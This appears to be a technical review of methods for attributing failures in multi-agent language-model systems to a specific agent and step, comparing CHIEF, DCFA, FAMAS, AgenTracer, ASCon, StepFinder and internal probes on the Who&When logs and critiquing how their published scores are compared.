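Replay requires a system that can safely run again, but most automated attribution methods can name an agent and a step from the log of the failed run alone. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on the 184 logs (126 short and 58 long) that Zhang and colleagues labelled for Who&When. Plain prompting is a strong baseline on these logs, with step scores of up to 52% on the short ones and 39% on the long ones for the best models of 2026.

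### Searching backwards through a graph

A log lists steps in the order in which they happened, but a step may depend on one that came much earlier. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, has a language model reconstruct these dependencies and then search them backwards:

1. The model divides the log into subtasks, using two worked solutions to similar tasks as a guide.
2. For each agent in a subtask, it records what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It also links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used.
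3. It writes a specification for each subtask, with a goal, the inputs needed, the evidence to check and the conditions for accepting the result.
4. Starting with the last subtask, it marks those that fail their specification, then the agents at fault within them, then the steps.
5. It discards marked steps that only passed on an earlier error, or whose error the agents later corrected.

The last stage of CHIEF also has a rule for loops. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the other agent if the planner tries sensible new approaches and that agent fails at each one.

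In one Who&When log, the coordinating agent notes the task's constraints at step 14, including a five-minute limit on walking. The browsing agent overlooks them at step 16, and the violation becomes visible at step 19. A specification that includes the walking limit would flag the browsing agent's result, and the link back to step 14 would show that the coordinating agent had already stated it.

The researchers tested partial versions of CHIEF with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and with the reference answer in every case:

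| Version | Correct step, long logs | Correct step, short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the whole log | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Graph only | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Graph and specifications | 22.4% | 34.1% |
| Graph and final screening | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| Complete | 29.3% | 52.0% |

The graph alone helped the model find the step but made it worse at naming the agent in long logs (38%, compared with 50% for the plain prompt). The specifications and the screening seem to work best together, at least on the short logs. On the long logs, the complete method found 17 steps and each two-part version found 13.

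CHIEF takes its worked solutions from the GAIA and AssistantBench benchmarks, which also supplied the Who&When tasks. The researchers excluded the task under diagnosis, but a company with a new workflow would have no library of solved examples. On a platform such as Dify, though, CHIEF would not need to infer the connections between nodes.

### Testing a suspect's neighbours

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, also build a graph, but use it to test an initial guess. A model first lists everything that looks wrong in the log. It then links one step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It names a suspect based on this graph and the full log.

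A second model then checks the suspect's neighbours in the graph. It writes corrected versions of the steps and predicts the final answer if the first *i* steps were correct and the rest stayed as they were. The credit for correcting step *i* is

Δ*S*(*i*) = *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1)

*S* measures how similar the predicted answer is to the reference answer. The search moves forwards and backwards from the suspect, each time to the neighbour with the largest positive Δ*S*, and stops when no neighbour has a positive Δ*S*. The model chooses the final answer from the steps on this path.

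In one example, the agents had to find the character missing from a short program in the language Unlambda. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution from them at step 12. DCFA named step 12, which matches the researchers' view that correcting either earlier step would not have been enough.

The similarity score is a weak part of the method. It compares the meaning of two texts, so a wrong answer of "$72 million" may score as very close to a correct answer of "$63 million". In the Unlambda case, the system answered with the letter "k" when the correct answer was a backtick, and it is unclear what partial similarity between two single characters would mean.

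Wang, Wang and colleagues ran six methods on all 184 logs with the same six language models, all from 2025. These are the average shares of labelled steps found:

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Binary search | 25.1% | 8.3% |
| A2P | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

A2P prompts the model to reason about causes and corrections. ECHO summarises the log at several levels of detail and combines several analyses by vote. DCFA uses the reference answer at several stages. The paper describes the test conditions as identical but does not state explicitly that every method received this answer.

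DCFA came first with all six models. On the short logs it correctly identified 9 to 20 more steps than the next best method, depending on the model, but on the long logs it identified only one to five more. The check on neighbouring steps raised the average running time from 32 seconds to 300 and added about two correct answers in each group, so most of the gain comes from the graph and the initial guess.

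### Counting actions in failed and successful runs

FAMAS, presented in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), repeats the whole task 20 times and looks for actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. Software engineers call this spectrum analysis, and *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems* had applied it to an earlier generation of agents.

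A language model first converts every log into a list of agents, actions and results. It merges entries that mean the same thing, so two searches with slightly different wording count as one action. FAMAS then scores each action in the original failed run:

*Score* = *α* × *K* × (1 + *β*) × (1 + *γ*)

*K* = ½ × [*F* / (*F* + *U*) + *F* / (*F* + *P*)]

- *F* and *P* are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action, and *U* is the number of failed runs without it. *K* is therefore high for an action that occurs in most failed runs and few successful ones.
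- *β* is the action's share of everything its agent did across all the runs.
- *γ* is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurs.
- *α* = 1 + log *f* / log(1/*λ*), where *f* is the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run and *λ* is 0.9.

If an action occurs *f* times in a run, that run adds *λ*^(*f* − 1) to *F* or *P* instead of 1, so repetition slightly weakens this part of the score.

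In the hypothetical case below, 12 of the 21 runs fail, including the original, and 9 succeed. The search is the real mistake.

| Action in the original run | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | *K* | *β* | *γ* | *α* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner writes a plan | 12 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| File agent opens a missing file | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
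| Search agent makes a vague search once | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Search agent makes the same search twice | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 7.58 | 12.38 |

The vague search has the highest *K*, but it ranks last if the agent makes it only once, because *β* and *γ* give higher scores to actions that an agent performs every time. Repeating the search once multiplies its score by more than seven and puts it first. Repetition can just as easily produce a wrong result. If the planner had also written its plan twice in the original run, and the model had merged the two plans, the harmless plan would score about 18 and FAMAS would name the planner instead.

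FAMAS found the labelled action in 24 of the 58 long logs (41.4%) and 30 of the 126 short ones (23.8%). With *K* alone and no allowance for repetition, it found the action in 14 long logs and 25 short ones. Most of the gain from the extra factors therefore came on the long logs, where agents have more chances to repeat a mistake.

The results depend heavily on the choice of formula. Tarantula, a well-known alternative, found only 2% of the labelled actions. It gives the same top score to every action that never occurs in a successful run, and Ge and colleagues counted ties as misses. This probably explains most of the difference.

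A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average and up to 248 minutes for the most complex systems. The method also needs both successful and failed runs. If all 20 reruns fail, the counts can't distinguish a harmful action from a routine one.

### Models that learn from labelled failures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the attributor AgenTracer-8B on TracerTraj, their mix of planted errors and corrected natural failures. They started from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the model reads a log and writes several answers, each naming an agent and a step. A program rewards each answer according to whether its agent and step match the labels, and training makes the better answers more likely.

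Once trained, the model needs no reruns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave its diagnoses to two existing multi-agent systems, MetaGPT and MaAS, and reported performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. This test is useful because a diagnosis can match a label without helping anyone repair the system.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) present a much smaller model, with fewer than 10 million parameters. They convert the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model combines these numbers with those of the steps before and after, using separate weights for each direction, because earlier steps show whether an action was reasonable and later ones show its effects. It then builds a profile of each agent from its steps and uses the profile to reassess each step, since an action that is odd for a file agent might be normal for a coder.

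On 790 test runs from an extended version of TracerTraj, ASCon found 63.3% of the labelled steps, compared with 52.7% for StepFinder, the next best method. (A later table in the paper lists 66.2% for the same complete model, and the difference is not explained.) On Who&When, with no further training, ASCon found only 20.1% of the steps (37 of 184) and StepFinder 19.0% (35 of 184). These large drops fit the earlier evidence that much of what models learn from planted errors does not carry over to natural ones.

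ASCon may be more useful as an aid to a language model. DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41 of the 184 steps by itself and 80 when Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's estimated probability for each step and agent to its prompt. This gain is surprisingly large, since ASCon and DeepSeek separately found at most 78 different steps. DeepSeek must sometimes have picked out the labelled step when ASCon had ranked it below its first choice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also improved, from 42 steps to 67.

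Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an inferred graph helps. ASCon normally links each step only to the next one. Replacing these links with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered step accuracy by about 6 percentage points on both coding and maths tasks. A model's guesses about which step influenced which can evidently add errors, and this is also a risk for CHIEF and DCFA.

### Scoring steps without generating text

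A language model that explains its diagnosis spends time writing. *StepFinder* avoids this by computing a score for every step and picking the highest. It reads the steps in both directions with a small neural network, compares each step with all the others, and then adds two adjustments:

*final score* = *learned score* + *β* × *change* − *γ* × (*t* − 1) / (*T* − 1)

*Change* measures how sharply the network's internal description of the run shifts around step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. The last term lowers the score of later steps, with no penalty for the first step and a full penalty of *γ* for the last. It reflects the researchers' belief that serious mistakes tend to occur early. (*β* and *γ* are adjustable weights here and have nothing to do with the quantities in FAMAS.)

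StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short log, 79% less than the fastest method based on a language model, GPT-4o reading the whole log, which took 2.92 seconds. On the long logs, StepFinder took 3.56 seconds, only 9% less than the 3.92 seconds for GPT-4o, presumably because reading the log takes most of the time. StepFinder found 29.6% of the labelled steps in the short logs and 23.0% in the long ones. On the short logs, the labelled step was among its top three choices about 60% of the time, so a developer could use it to decide where to look first.

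Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no labelled failures at all. They use two versions of one language model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and compare the probability that each version gives to every token an agent wrote:

*A* = *β* × log(*p*after / *p*before)

If the earlier version gives a token a probability of 8% and the later one gives it 2%, the natural logarithm of the later probability divided by the earlier one is −1.39, which suggests that training discouraged this choice. The method combines the values within each step and names the step with the lowest total. The proof behind it assumes that the model is fully optimised and that the exact version from which its reinforcement learning started is available. Companies rarely release that version, so Oh and colleagues mostly used a substitute. Even so, their method performed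 nearly as well as AgenTracer-8B on the long Who&When logs.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model might recognise the faulty step and still give the wrong answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) tests for this by examining the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a log.

The researchers recorded the internal state at the last token of each step, at two points in every layer of the model. On a set of training logs, they then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that gives each step a score:

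*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the internal state, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that labelled steps score higher than the rest. On a new log, the probe's prediction is the step with the highest score. The language model does not change.

The second technique, grafting, changes the model's answer. It uses attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text affects the current token. The researchers identified "locator" heads, which tended to attend most to the labelled step in the training logs, and "writer" heads, which contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. On a new log, up to five locator heads vote for a step, and the graft pushes the writer heads towards that step's number.

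These are the results for Qwen 7B, counted out of 63 short and 28 long logs:

| Method | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 9 (14.3%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| Linear probe | 30 (47.6%) | 8 (28.6%) |
| Graft | 19 (30.2%) | 3 (10.7%) |

With the probe, a small model came close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 32 of the same 63 steps with a plain prompt. The graft did far better than prompting on the short logs. On the long logs, it added only one correct step and identified the right agent in 9 of 28 logs, compared with 18 for the best prompt.

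### Knowledge or a learned pattern?

The researchers conclude that the models "know" which step failed but do not say so. The probe's accuracy does not show this, because the probe learned from labels and the prompted model did not. A model's internal state at the end of a step also carries information about the step's position, its length and the agent that acted. A probe could learn that early, long steps by a certain kind of agent often cause the failures in Who&When. It could then use that information to find the failed step even if the model had not identified the step as wrong.

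Position alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, since always naming the first step is right in only 16% of the short logs. Position, agent and length together might explain much more. The study reports no probe trained on only those features, so it is unknown how much of the 47.6% they explain.

A probe on the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, found 36.5% of the error steps in the short logs, even though the model has one-fourteenth as many parameters as Qwen 7B. It would be surprising if so weak a model had understood that many failures in web research, so at least part of the signal is probably something simpler, such as a surface pattern.

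The study also does not explain how the researchers chose which layer to report. Qwen 7B has 28 layers, so there were 56 probes to choose from. If they chose the probe that scored best on the test logs, the published figure is too high. Choosing the probe on separate logs would avoid this.

The graft may not be better evidence, even though the model itself gives the answer. The researchers used labels to select the locator heads, and the graft pushes the model to output whatever step those heads chose. A strong enough push would make the model repeat any number. Comparing the graft with the heads' vote alone would show whether the model contributes anything to the answer.

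### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* lists FAMAS at 41.4% and CHIEF at 29.3% on the long logs in the same column, but the two scores measure different things. FAMAS merges repeated actions, so it can be scored as correct without distinguishing a search at step 3 from the same search at step 21, while CHIEF has to name the exact step. FAMAS also had the results of 20 more runs and used an older language model.

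Accuracy also depends on whether a method has access to the reference answer. CHIEF found 52.0% of the responsible steps in the short logs with the answer and 45.6% without it. EMFA found 50.0% without the answer, so the comparable figure for CHIEF is 45.6%.

Even the number of logs varies. CHIEF's scores on the short logs fit 125 logs with DeepSeek-V3.2 but 126 with other models. This difference alone puts DeepSeek-V3.2 (52.0%) ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet (51.6%), since both scores correspond to 65 correct steps. Averaging methods also differ. DCFA's overall score of 32.7% gives the short and long groups equal weight, but counting every log equally would make it 37.2%.

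The same method can also get very different scores from different teams. CHIEF's paper lists ECHO at 28.1% on the long logs. ECHO has no official code, so Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote their own version from its description, which scored between 13.8% and 20.7%. AgenTracer-8B's published scores without the reference answer amount to 59 correct steps out of 184, but Jiang and colleagues found 49. A new method can therefore appear to beat an old one because somebody ran the old one badly or copied a favourable score from another paper.

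### Tuning to a small test set

With 58 long logs, each correct answer adds 1.7 percentage points to a method's accuracy. A team might try 20 versions of a method, each of which would find 25% of the labelled steps in a very large collection of similar logs. If the versions' results on the 58 logs were independent, the best one would score about 35% by luck. Versions of one method tend to succeed on the same logs, so luck would raise the best score by less than this, but the increase could still exceed the difference between many published methods.

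*StepFinder* chose its settings for the short and long logs separately by trying many combinations, and mentions no held-out logs for making the choice. The weight on position, for example, is 0.4 for short logs and 0.75 for long ones. One version's first choice was the correct step in 23.0% of the long logs. Another version, selected for the accuracy of its top three choices, was right with its first choice in only 16.7%, a difference of about four logs. Oh and colleagues similarly picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, though they report that a single fixed rule also beat their baselines.

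The problem grows as more teams use the same logs, because researchers are more likely to publish the methods that happen to do well on them. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, as In and colleagues argue, so a method may gain a few points by matching the three annotators' habits. Teams could reduce both risks by choosing their settings on other labelled runs, such as those in TraceElephant, and running the finished method on Who&When only once.
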